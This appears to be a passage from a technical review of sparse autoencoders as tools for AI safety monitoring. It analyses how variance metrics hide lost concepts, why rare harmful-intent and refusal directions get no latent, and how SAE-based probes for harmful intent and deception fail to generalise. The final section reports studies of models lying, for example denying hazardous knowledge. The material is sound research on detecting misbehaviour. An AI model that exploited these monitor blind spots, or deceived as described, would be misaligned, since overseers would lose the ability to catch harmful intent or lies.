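Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect in ten language models. They trained TopK SAEs on middle layers, with 64 active latents and four times as many latents as dimensions. The direction of greatest variance, called the first principal component or PC1, accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance. If $w_1$ is its share, the weighted average becomes

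$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} .$$

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. Dropping it and rearranging gives

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1} .$$

In the example with 98%, this *dominance factor* is 50. An SAE that explained 99.5% of the total variance would leave 25% of everything outside PC1 unexplained. The measured ratios matched the formula to within 0.2%:

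| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained | Unexplained outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | about 890 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% | 4.5 |

Qwen has the best score in the table and the worst reconstruction of everything outside PC1.

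Published SAEs mostly have less misleading scores. Delisle and Tan found median ratios of 1.02–1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, partly because of how their developers normalise activations or exclude special tokens. The newer Gemma Scope 2 had a ratio of 2.1. Qwen Scope's ratio was about 99 on all tokens, but it fell to about 1.03 in early and middle layers when the most extreme 0.8% of activations were excluded, which its developers had also done before training. An accurate score can still be poor. The Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs in the test left 13–44% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

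### Latents that cancel one another

PC1 also distorts which latents look important. Consider an activation $a\,v$, where $v$ is the dominant direction and $a$ is positive. A single latent along $v$ reconstructs it exactly. So do two latents with directions

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u,$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. If each has the value $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their components along $u$ cancel and the sum is $a\,v$. A TopK SAE limits only the number of active latents, so it has no reason to prefer one latent to two as long as both fit within $k$. The choice of $u$ and $\theta$ is also free, so there are infinitely many exact solutions, and training runs with different seeds can settle on different ones.

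With $\theta = 80°$, the directions from two runs that chose perpendicular $u$'s have a cosine similarity of only 0.03 in absolute value. Setting one latent of the pair to zero leaves a squared error of $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta) \approx 8.3a^2$, while setting both to zero leaves $a^2$. Almost all of the larger error lies along $u$, because the zeroed latent no longer cancels the remaining latent's component in that direction. Each latent therefore looks vital, although it may represent only half of an arbitrary pair.

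Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero in the reconstruction. They counted a latent as matched if another run had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match. About 27 of 50 random latents would have had none, which is in line with the general instability of SAEs across seeds. Four other models gave similar results. The latents responsible were partly aligned with the first principal component and made up about 1% of the dictionary.

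Cancellation explains the damage well. Removing only the part of each top latent's contribution perpendicular to PC1 left the GPT-2 SAE's reconstruction of PC1 unchanged, but raised the loss by 97% as much as removing the whole latent.

The figure of 47 depends on how one measures importance. Leaving each text's first token out of the ranking raised the share of matched latents in GPT-2 from 5.5% to 70%, with no change to the SAEs. Replacing a latent's non-zero values with other values it takes when active, instead of zero, raised the share to 83%. In Pythia-1.4B, the same replacement raised the share to only 27.5%, so setting latents to zero isn't always the main problem. The effect didn't appear in the study's two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, where 87% and 92% of the top latents recurred.

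An L1 penalty removes most of the ambiguity because it penalises the total value of the latents. The pair's total is $a/\cos\theta$, or 5.8 times the value of the single latent when $\theta = 80°$. Adding this penalty to the TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised the match rate for the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed L0 and the error outside PC1 by less than 1% each. However, the penalty can also favour absorption, so reproducible latents may still be the wrong ones.

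### Training without the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan propose a remedy they call *bypass*. They subtract each centred activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction before passing the result to the model. The model keeps the signal it needs for attention sinks, but the SAE no longer has to represent it.

In the models with unstable top latents, bypass raised the share that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction improved much less consistently:

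| Model | Unexplained outside PC1, standard | With bypass | Reduction in added model loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.0% | 21.8% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5% | 24.3% | 3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.7% | 22.3% | 10% |
| GPT-2 | 14.1% | 13.7% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20.8% | 20.6% | 5% |

The last column compares how much the model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Only Qwen gained a lot, and two thirds of its improvement in reconstruction came from the 2% of tokens with massive activations. On those tokens, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents for PC1. On ordinary Qwen tokens it used about 27, compared with three in GPT-2. Bypass reduced the squared error on ordinary Qwen tokens by 15%, so a monitor that reads ordinary tokens would benefit less than the headline figure suggests.

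The latent ranking of an existing SAE can be fixed without retraining. Delisle and Tan excluded latents whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 was at least 0.01, which removed 2% of the latents in GPT-2. Of the 50 most important remaining latents, 77.5% recurred in another run. This helps people choose latents, but it doesn't change the reconstruction, so it recovers nothing from the error term.

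*Whitening* goes further than bypass by rescaling all the principal directions toward equal variance before training, so the smaller ones count for more in the loss. On Qwen, it reduced the error outside PC1 by 39%, compared with 38% for bypass using the same number of coefficients. But it also raised the total error to 2.4 times its standard value, so anyone choosing between SAEs by variance explained would have rejected it.

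### What a large residue says about a safety concept

Even the score outside PC1 averages over thousands of directions, weighting each by its variance. If the variance outside PC1 is 1, the rare concept in the first example accounts for 0.000009 of it. Qwen's unexplained 33% equals the variance of more than 36,000 concepts of that size, but the SAE could have kept all of them and lost other things. An SAE that explained 99.999% of this variance could still have lost the rare concept entirely.

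Reconstruction error can matter little for classifying text. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 latents to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions in labelled text. Bypass removed a third of Qwen's error outside PC1 but raised average accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, and average accuracy changed by less than one point in every model they tested. What bypass recovered was mostly irrelevant to these tasks or already available from other latents. But these concepts are common in text and the classifiers averaged latents over many tokens, so the result may not hold for a faint sign of harmful intent on a few tokens.

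To find out whether an SAE lost a particular concept, researchers have to measure the error along that concept's own direction. They could train a linear probe with weights $b$ on activations with and without harmful intent, then take new labelled examples and compute the difference $\Delta$ between the average vectors of the two groups. Because $x = \hat x + e$,

$$\langle b, \Delta x\rangle = \langle b, \Delta \hat x\rangle + \langle b, \Delta e\rangle .$$

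If the last term is 90% of the left-hand side, the reconstruction preserves only 10% of the difference that the probe relies on. If the last term is close to zero, the reconstruction preserves the difference on average, although the right latent may still not fire.

The result depends on a well-trained probe. In *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, probes on the error term at first seemed slightly more accurate than probes on the whole activation. This was probably due to poor training settings, and the order reversed with properly fitted logistic regression. Researchers also need to compute the difference separately for each kind of harmful request, because an SAE that keeps the signal for threats but loses it for requests disguised as fiction could still get a good average.

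## Why rare safety concepts may get no latent of their own

Training and variance explained both depend on the average squared error, so a rare concept gets little weight in training, and losing it barely changes the variance explained.

### What a latent saves

Suppose a concept is present on a share $p$ of tokens, always at strength $a$, in a direction perpendicular to everything the dictionary already reconstructs. Without a latent for the concept, the SAE leaves an extra squared error of $a^2$ on those tokens. A perfect latent removes it and so lowers the expected squared error by

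$$p\,a^2 .$$

Giving a latent to an everyday concept that appears on 1% of tokens ($p = 0.01$) with strength $a = 1$ reduces the expected squared reconstruction error by $pa^2 = 0.01$. For a concept that is five times as strong ($a^2 = 25$) but appears on only one token in 100,000, the reduction is 0.00025, or one-fortieth as much. At that frequency, the concept would need a strength of about 32 to match the everyday concept's reduction.

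The rare concept also competes for latents with finer distinctions within common concepts. A second latent for the everyday concept lowers the training loss more than the rare concept's only latent would if it improves the reconstruction by more than 2.5% of the everyday concept's squared length. An SAE may therefore learn several latents for different kinds of punctuation before it learns one for requests about poisons.

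The formula assumes a constant strength, a perfect encoder and no overlap with other latents. Overlap usually makes things worse for the rare concept. If existing latents for "poison" and "question" already reconstruct 80% of the concept, its own latent saves only the remaining fifth, and the ratio rises from 40 to 200. An L1 penalty helps the rare concept slightly. The best value for the latent becomes $a - \lambda/2$ and the net saving becomes $p\,(a - \lambda/2)^2$, so the penalty reduces the saving by a smaller fraction for strong concepts. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the ratio falls from 40 to 25.

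Whether a concept gets its own latent depends on how often its direction is active in the SAE's training data, which may differ from how often the dangerous behaviour occurs. Lies are common in fiction, for example, even if a model rarely lies about its own work.

### Frequency and dictionary size

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured how common a concept has to be to get its own latent. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but in the largest SAE they found latents for only about 60% of them.

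They then tested 100 to 200 single-word names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each name, they took the five most active latents, had the model explain them, and asked a person whether any explanation singled out that name. In all three SAEs, a name had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was a little under one occurrence in 12 million tokens.

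The saving formula predicts this pattern if concepts are about equally strong and follow Zipf's law, under which the $r$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $1/r$. If a dictionary keeps the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest one it keeps then has a frequency proportional to $1/N$. Templeton and colleagues also mention Zipf's law, but only as speculation. Their test covers only names, so the threshold for an abstract concept such as deception could be quite different.

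*Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents, some 80 times as many as its largest dictionary had. If the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents, computation grows with the square of that number, so training would take roughly 7,000 times as much. According to the paper, finding every concept in every layer would probably take far more computation than training the language model did.

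A concept without its own latent may still be in the reconstruction through a combination of other latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City. A monitor could use such a combination, but someone would have to know which latents to combine.

A shortage of latents can't be the whole explanation, though. About 65% of the latents in the 34-million SAE were dead, which left more than 20 million unused while some boroughs had none. (A few of these may simply have been very rare, since "dead" meant that a latent didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens.)

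### Slow learning with room to spare

SAEs also learn rare concepts slowly. Vafaii and colleagues show that the average gradient on a latent's dictionary direction is proportional to how often the latent fires, so the same error in the direction produces a much smaller correction for a rare concept. With 16,384 concepts whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, plain gradient descent takes at least 16,384 times as long to correct the slowest direction as the fastest. Adam, the optimiser used to train most SAEs, adjusts step sizes automatically, which lowers this minimum ratio to 128 under simplified assumptions.

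BeFOND's dictionary updates divide out how often each concept occurs. In theory, every concept then has the same learning rate, provided the model's estimates of how often latents fire, alone and together, match the data. When Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on artificial data with exactly as many latents as concepts, it detected the rarest quarter of the concepts better than all the SAEs in the comparison. SAEs therefore miss rare concepts partly because of how they are optimised, and better training could reduce the problem without a wider dictionary.

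In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of unequal frequencies on synthetic data generated from 3,200 concepts. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20. When all the concepts were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When frequencies ranged from about three in a million to 6%, it recovered 43%, almost all of them common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9%, though all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Those three also failed when frequencies were equal, so rarity doesn't explain their results. With 20 active concepts in 100 dimensions, the data were far more crowded than a language model's activations, so the exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to language models.

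In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens of real activations. Like Liu, they found that latents keep changing after reconstruction levels off. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that passed a strict one-to-one matching test rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Stopping training when reconstruction levels off may therefore leave an SAE with less stable latents and without some rarer concepts.

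### The refusal direction in two dictionaries

The clearest safety example concerns refusal. Chat models learn to decline harmful requests, and Andy Arditi and colleagues had found in 2024 that one direction in the activations is closely tied to this behaviour. It is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions:

$$r = \bar x_{\text{harmful}} - \bar x_{\text{harmless}} .$$

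In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested how well SAEs reconstruct $r$. They trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Both had 32,768 latents, an L1 penalty and identical settings, and each trained on 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, which is largely web text, and the other used real conversations with chatbots. The researchers put the Pile text into the model's chat format, so the absence of that format can't explain the difference between the two SAEs' results.

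The usual scores show two ordinary SAEs, each somewhat better on its own kind of text:

| SAE trained on | Variance explained, chat | L0, chat | Variance explained, web text | L0, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.2% | 57 | 74.2% | 71 |
| Web text | 75.4% | 75 | 80.8% | 63 |

They then passed the activations for 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions through each SAE, using the last token before the model's reply. Because the decoder is linear and its bias cancels, the reconstructed difference is

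$$\hat r = \sum_i \left(\bar z_{i,\text{harmful}} - \bar z_{i,\text{harmless}}\right) d_i .$$

The chat SAE's $\hat r$ had a much higher cosine similarity with $r$ than the web-text SAE's did, and a much smaller relative squared error. An SAE trained on only 100 million tokens of instructions, without the replies, also beat the web-text SAE.

To see how many latents carried the direction, Kissane and colleagues ranked the latents by the size of the difference in brackets, kept the top $k$, and refitted their coefficients to match $r$. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE. The six-percentage-point gap in variance explained greatly understated how differently the two SAEs represented refusal. The web-text SAE lost part of the concept and spread the rest across many latents.

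The latents also fired on different text. The chat SAE's top latent fired on the formatting tokens at the end of harmful requests. The web-text SAE's top two fired at the end of assistant replies and on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web-text latent that most closely matched the refusal direction fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", which suggests a broader concept of text that mentions harm. Kissane and colleagues suggest that web text often mentions harm but rarely contains harmful instructions, so a separate latent for such instructions would reduce reconstruction error only slightly. They did not count how often either occurs, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

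They also trained SAEs on the base model, the version before chat training. A base-model SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than a chat-model SAE trained on web text, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model.

The study covers one small model, with one run per dataset. Runs with different random seeds can share fewer than half their latents, so some of the differences between individual latents may be due to chance. Kissane and colleagues didn't vary the sparsity penalty or test TopK or JumpReLU SAEs, and they left open whether a wider web-text SAE would have closed the gap.

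### Old latents on new inputs

In *Feature Drift*, a larger study, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that a dictionary trained on web text still represents part of the refusal direction. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on six base models and applied them to the corresponding chat models. Switching to both a chat model and chat text typically raised unexplained variance by only about 7–8 percentage points.

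In Gemma 2 2B, they found latents that fired on harmful instructions in the chat model but mostly not in the base model. They call this *feature drift*, and argue that chat training changes when existing latents fire more than it creates new concepts. They then combined the latents that responded most to harmful instructions, allowing only positive coefficients, to approximate the chat model's refusal direction:

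| Latents combined | Cosine similarity | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.991 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.912 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.738 |

Sixty-four random directions would reach a cosine similarity of about 0.17 at most, so these latents carry part of the refusal direction. But they leave 74% of its squared length unexplained. The rest could be in other latents, including those this method excludes because they fire on harmless instructions. It could also be in the error term, in which case the dictionary would lack something that chat training added or strengthened.

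Only 5 of the 64 latents were also among the top 64 in the base model. Part of that difference may arise because the base model has no chat format, so Galichin and colleagues had to read its activations at a different token. If drift is common, labels become unreliable even when the dictionary is adequate. Someone who labelled a latent from the base model's behaviour on web text might not know that it responds to harmful requests in the chat model.

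### Changing the training data

The direct remedy is to oversample the rare concept. In the first example, raising its frequency from one token in 100,000 to one in 2,500 makes its latent reduce the training loss as much as the everyday concept's latent does, and the concept still makes up only 0.04% of the data.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that the 34-million-latent SAE had few latents specific to biological weapons, and the most relevant ones concerned materials for dangerous or illegal items in general. After the team added synthetic text on the subject to the training data, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts fired on discussions of modifying pathogens. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* that the same technique improved latent-based classifiers on every test set except the human-written one,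 possibly because the synthetic examples differed from what people actually ask. Where classifiers on latents did worse than classifiers on whole activations, adding the SAE's reconstruction error closed the gap, so the latents had still missed some useful information.

One can also train an SAE on a single subject. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on medical text and found latents for infectious mononucleosis and for taste sensations. Several of the Gemma Scope latents they list for comparison fired on words such as "often", "get" and "a".

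In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started from a small sample of text and searched a large collection for similar text. For physics, they expanded a sample of about 9,000 tokens to 13.9 million and continued training an existing SAE on the expanded set. The latents of that SAE covered more of the rare physics vocabulary than those of an SAE that continued training on the full collection.

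Narrow training has a cost, because latents that move to a new subject leave an old one. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid this by freezing the original SAE and training a second one, with 1,024 latents, to predict its error term on the chosen subject. On Qwen 2.5 7B, adding the two outputs gave:

| Text | Variance explained, original SAE | With second dictionary |
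|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% |

On general text, the score stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the original 71.9%. Retraining the whole SAE on UN debates scored higher on the debates, at 85.0%, but reduced the general score to 51.5%. But a second dictionary can only add what the first left out, so it can't repair absorption.

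### Concepts that nobody has named

All of these methods need examples, or at least a subject to search for. Researchers have these for harmful requests and refusals. But a model might also represent something dangerous that nobody has thought to look for, and researchers can't oversample examples of it.

*Position* (2025) recommends SAEs for discovering unknowns, and they do find unexpected concepts. While studying deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a latent for internal conflict that they say they might not have predicted. They also found that one latent often responds both to discussion of a concept and to instances of it. The latent for security vulnerabilities, for example, fired on descriptions of flaws and on flawed code. A concept that is rare in practice could therefore get a latent because people write about it. This helps least with strategies that a model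 develops in its own training and that nobody has described.

Widening the dictionary doesn't require naming any concepts, but it takes a lot of compute and may improve detection only slightly. When Vafaii and colleagues widened BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs from 16,384 latents to 524,288, the accuracy of single latents at detecting labelled concepts rose by only about 0.6 percentage points. They trained on just 50 million tokens, so longer training might help more. A wider dictionary also makes false matches more likely. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that scores for matching latents to concepts rise with dictionary size even in untrained SAEs. In the same study, the data contained too few examples of birds with purple underparts to learn from, so the latent matched to that concept retrieved four images, none of which showed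 such a bird.

Another option is to change the loss so that it puts more weight on badly reconstructed tokens, whatever they contain. Muhamed and colleagues use a *tilted* loss,

$$\frac1t \log\left(\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right),$$

where $L_i$ is the ordinary loss on token $i$ of a batch of $N$. Each token's influence on training is proportional to $e^{tL_i}$, so a large $t$ pushes the SAE to reduce its worst errors. They report that this improves the detection of rare concepts at some cost in precision. It helps most with concepts that are rare but strong. With $t = 1$, a missing concept of strength 5 adds 25 to a token's loss and makes that token dominate the batch. A missing concept of strength 0.3 adds 0.09 and raises the token's weight by only 9%, which is far too little to offset a frequency of one in 100,000.

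## Whether monitors built on sparse codes miss what they watch for

A concept can lack its own latent and still be detectable from a combination of others, so gaps in a dictionary don't directly show how often a monitor will fail. To measure that, researchers train classifiers on SAE latents and compare them with linear probes on the same activations. The linear probes usually do better. Knowing why helps in improving the monitor, because a better dictionary, a larger set of latents and a narrower target solve different problems.

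### Discarded, scattered or never one concept

If a monitor that reads a few latents performs badly, the SAE may have discarded the information or scattered it over many latents, through splitting or absorption. Or the model may not represent the target as a single concept. People group threats, fraud and requests for poison under "harmful intent", but a model could represent them with no shared direction.

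Researchers can narrow this down by training four probes on the same labelled examples: one on the activation, one on its reconstruction, one on all the latents and one on a few latents. Because the decoder is linear, a probe with weights $b$ on the reconstruction computes

$$\langle b, \hat x\rangle = \langle b, b_{\text{dec}}\rangle + \sum_i z_i \langle b, d_i\rangle,$$

which is a constant plus a weighted sum of latents. A probe on all the latents can choose each weight freely, so with enough examples it should do at least as well as the probe on the reconstruction.

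| Activation | Reconstruction | All latents | A few latents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Poor | Poor | Poor | The code discarded the information |
| Good | Good | Good | Poor | The information is scattered, or the target is several concepts |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | The activation has no linear signal for the target |

A probe on the error term can't replace one on the reconstruction as a test of whether a sparse code misses a concept, because the concept can be readable from the error term and still be present in the code. When Bricken and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect prompts about bioweapons, the error term alone worked about as well as the latents or the whole activation. They suggest that shrinkage from the L1 penalty leaves a small remnant of each active latent in the error term.

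The four probes also can't distinguish a scattered concept from a target that was never one concept, since a dense probe can combine several unrelated directions. Researchers can test for this by training the dense probe on some kinds of harmful request and testing it on others. Suppose requests of kind $i$ add $a\,g + u_i$ to the activation, where $g$ is a direction that all kinds share, $u_i$ is specific to the kind, and all these directions are perpendicular unit vectors. Averaging the difference from harmless requests over kinds 1 and 2 gives a probe with weights $a\,g + \tfrac12(u_1 + u_2)$. It scores those two kinds $a^2 + \tfrac12$ and an unseen third kind $a^2$. With $a = 1$, the unseen kind scores 1 instead of 1.5 and is still easy to detect. With $a = 0$, the kinds share no direction, and the unseen kind scores zero, the same as a harmless request.

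### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent. They expected a probe on a few latents to generalise better than a dense probe, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

The experiment used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless instructions from another. The 3,850 examples for testing generalisation came from different collections and included ways of disguising harmful requests that didn't appear in training. Some harmless examples contained alarming text but asked for something innocent, such as a list of synonyms for its key words. A request counted as harmful even if the model complied, so the target was the user's intent, not the model's refusal.

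The study measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The dense probe scored 1.0 on both the training data and new examples of the same type, and 0.999 on the shifted data. The training score proves little, because a probe with 3,584 weights, one for each dimension of this model, could fit almost any labelling of 4,046 examples. The score on shifted data is much better evidence that the activations contain a usable signal.

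Probes using a single latent couldn't fit even the training data. Probes with about five or more latents came close to the dense probe on familiar data but did distinctly worse on the shifted data, the opposite of the pattern Smith and colleagues had predicted. Two ways of choosing the latents gave similar results, so a bad selection method probably wasn't the cause.

The probe on the reconstruction shows that the SAE had discarded part of the signal:

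| SAE | AUROC lost, familiar data | AUROC lost, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.048 in AUROC could be serious for a monitor. The share of pairs of harmful and harmless requests that the probe ranks wrongly rises from about one in a thousand to one in twenty. If scores for the two kinds of request are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests would catch about 98% of harmful ones at an AUROC of 0.999, but only about half at 0.951. Almost none of this loss would have been visible in the test on familiar data.

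The original SAE was trained on web text formatted as user prompts, with no model replies. Fine-tuning it on real conversations closed about half the gap between latents and dense probes. But fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of what the reconstruction had lost on shifted data, which suggests that it mostly gathered the signal into fewer latents. Retraining from scratch on conversations worked about as well. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's data made no significant difference, so a lack of relevant examples is unlikely to be the whole problem.

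The results therefore support both discarding and scattering. They don't rule out the third explanation, because the dense probe might combine many concepts that the model represents separately. Smith and colleagues consider this possible but note that it would make the probe's good generalisation surprising. Their shifted data varied the source and disguise of requests more clearly than the kind of harm, so the test is weaker evidence for a direction that all kinds of harm share. They guess that several causes contribute, including latents for accidental patterns that are just as easy to select as latents for the real signal.

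### Sparse probes on 113 datasets

Harmful intent could be an unrepresentative test case. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary methods on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from identifying basketball players to judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. The main tests used Gemma 2 9B, with probes on 16 or 128 latents from dictionaries of up to a million.

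Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes help someone who wants the best classifier and doesn't care how it works. For each task, they trained five kinds of classifier on the activations, chose the best one on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the choice with SAE probes among the candidates. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance because their validation scores overstated how good they were.

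They then made the tasks harder, since an interpretable code might help most when a dense probe has too little to learn from. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and randomly changed up to half of the labels. On average, SAE probes gave no improvement in any of these conditions. Newer SAE designs didn't do significantly better than older ones either, although they had better reconstruction at a given sparsity.

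On eight tasks with shifted test data, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. This is feature splitting by language. The label was accurate for the English examples but didn't indicate this limitation.

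Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether accidental patterns explained the poor generalisation. They asked a language model to rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then removed the less relevant ones. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on the living-room task and 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift, and even the relevant latents were tied to the original kind of text.

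### How a code can help without adding information

An SAE computes its code from the activation alone. If $c$ is the label to predict, then

$$I(c; z) \le I(c; x),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The reason is simple: anyone who has $x$ can run the encoder and get $z$. Every classifier on the code is therefore also a classifier on the activation, with the encoder as its first step. If people could use any classifier and had unlimited examples, an SAE could never improve the result.

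An SAE's nonlinear encoder can let a linear probe detect a concept that it couldn't detect from the original activations. Suppose a coordinate takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the target is present at −1 and 1 but absent at 0. A linear probe on this coordinate has a single threshold, so it gets at most two of the three cases right. An SAE with one latent for each direction turns the three values into the codes (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0). A linear probe on these codes can add the two latents to get 1, 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.5 then classifies every case correctly.

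A sparse code can also help when labelled examples are scarce. With 20 examples, ten of them positive, a dense probe in 3,584 dimensions can normally fit any labels, including random ones. A single latent is a much more restricted classifier. If a dictionary had 16,384 irrelevant latents, each firing on half of examples at random, the chance that any of them fired on exactly the ten positive examples would be about 1.6%. A latent that matches all 20 labels is therefore probably related to the target, though it could still track an accidental property of the examples.

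In a post on the study of 113 datasets, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels describe probing sparse codes as a trade-off between the information lost in the code and the benefit of searching among meaningful latents. They had expected the benefit to outweigh the loss in difficult conditions, but on average it didn't. Restricting a probe to these latents helps only if one of them closely matches the target. Otherwise the restriction rules out good probes as well as bad ones, and ordinary penalties on large weights already keep dense probes from overfitting too badly.

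The benefit is clear on a dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, where many of the labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with about 25% of the original labels. They then trained classifiers on the original labels and compared them on the sentences with apparently wrong labels. A classifier using a single latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the majority more often than a probe on 128 latents, which in turn beat the dense probe. The single-latent classifier was too simple to fit the labelling mistakes.

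### When dense probes fail too

In some comparisons, the problem is with the target rather than the SAE. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied "answerability", whether a model has what it needs to answer a question. They used 2,000 reading-comprehension questions to search for useful latents in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents. On new questions of the same type, the best single latents were right about 80% of the time and a dense probe about 90%.

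The dense probe and the latents both became unreliable on other kinds of question. At layer 31, the dense probe and several latents worked well on equations with missing variables. The dense probe did badly on questions about celebrities and obscure names, where a few of the latents did fairly well. The chosen latents did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Dense probes trained on different random samples of the data had very similar directions, so their failure to generalise wasn't just noise from a small sample.

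This pattern is consistent with the target being several concepts rather than one. A missing date in a passage, an unknown variable in an equation and an unfamiliar person are all reasons not to answer, but a model could represent them separately. However, Heindrich and colleagues found that an earlier layer had good latents for the equations, the celebrities and the yes-or-no questions, but the search on reading-comprehension data had selected different ones. Combining more of the selected latents improved accuracy on familiar questions but didn't beat the best single latent on the rest.

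These latents show that the code held useful information, but not that any of them represents answerability in general. Among 131,000 latents, some may match a quirk of a particular dataset. For example, the unanswerable yes-or-no questions came from pairing questions with the wrong passages, so a latent that detects a topic mismatch could identify them.

Results for deception are similar. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared activations from layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B with codes from an SAE with about 131,000 latents. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie.

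One probe used the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its last response was deceptive. To estimate how much signal was available, the researchers also trained probes on these activations from half of each test set and tested them on the other half. The table gives AUROC for activations and SAE codes.

| Kind of lie | Trained elsewhere: activation | Trained elsewhere: SAE | Trained on same kind: activation | Trained on same kind: SAE |
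|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself in a game | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of a user's gender | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Probes trained on the same kind of examples they were tested on had an average AUROC of 0.77 with both SAE codes and activations, so the SAE kept nearly all of the signal they could learn. Probes trained on other kinds of examples were close to chance, or below it, with either input, so replacing the SAE codes with activations wouldn't have fixed the monitor. Other probes that read the response itself did better on the game, where logistic regression scored 0.67 with both inputs, but not on most of the other lies.

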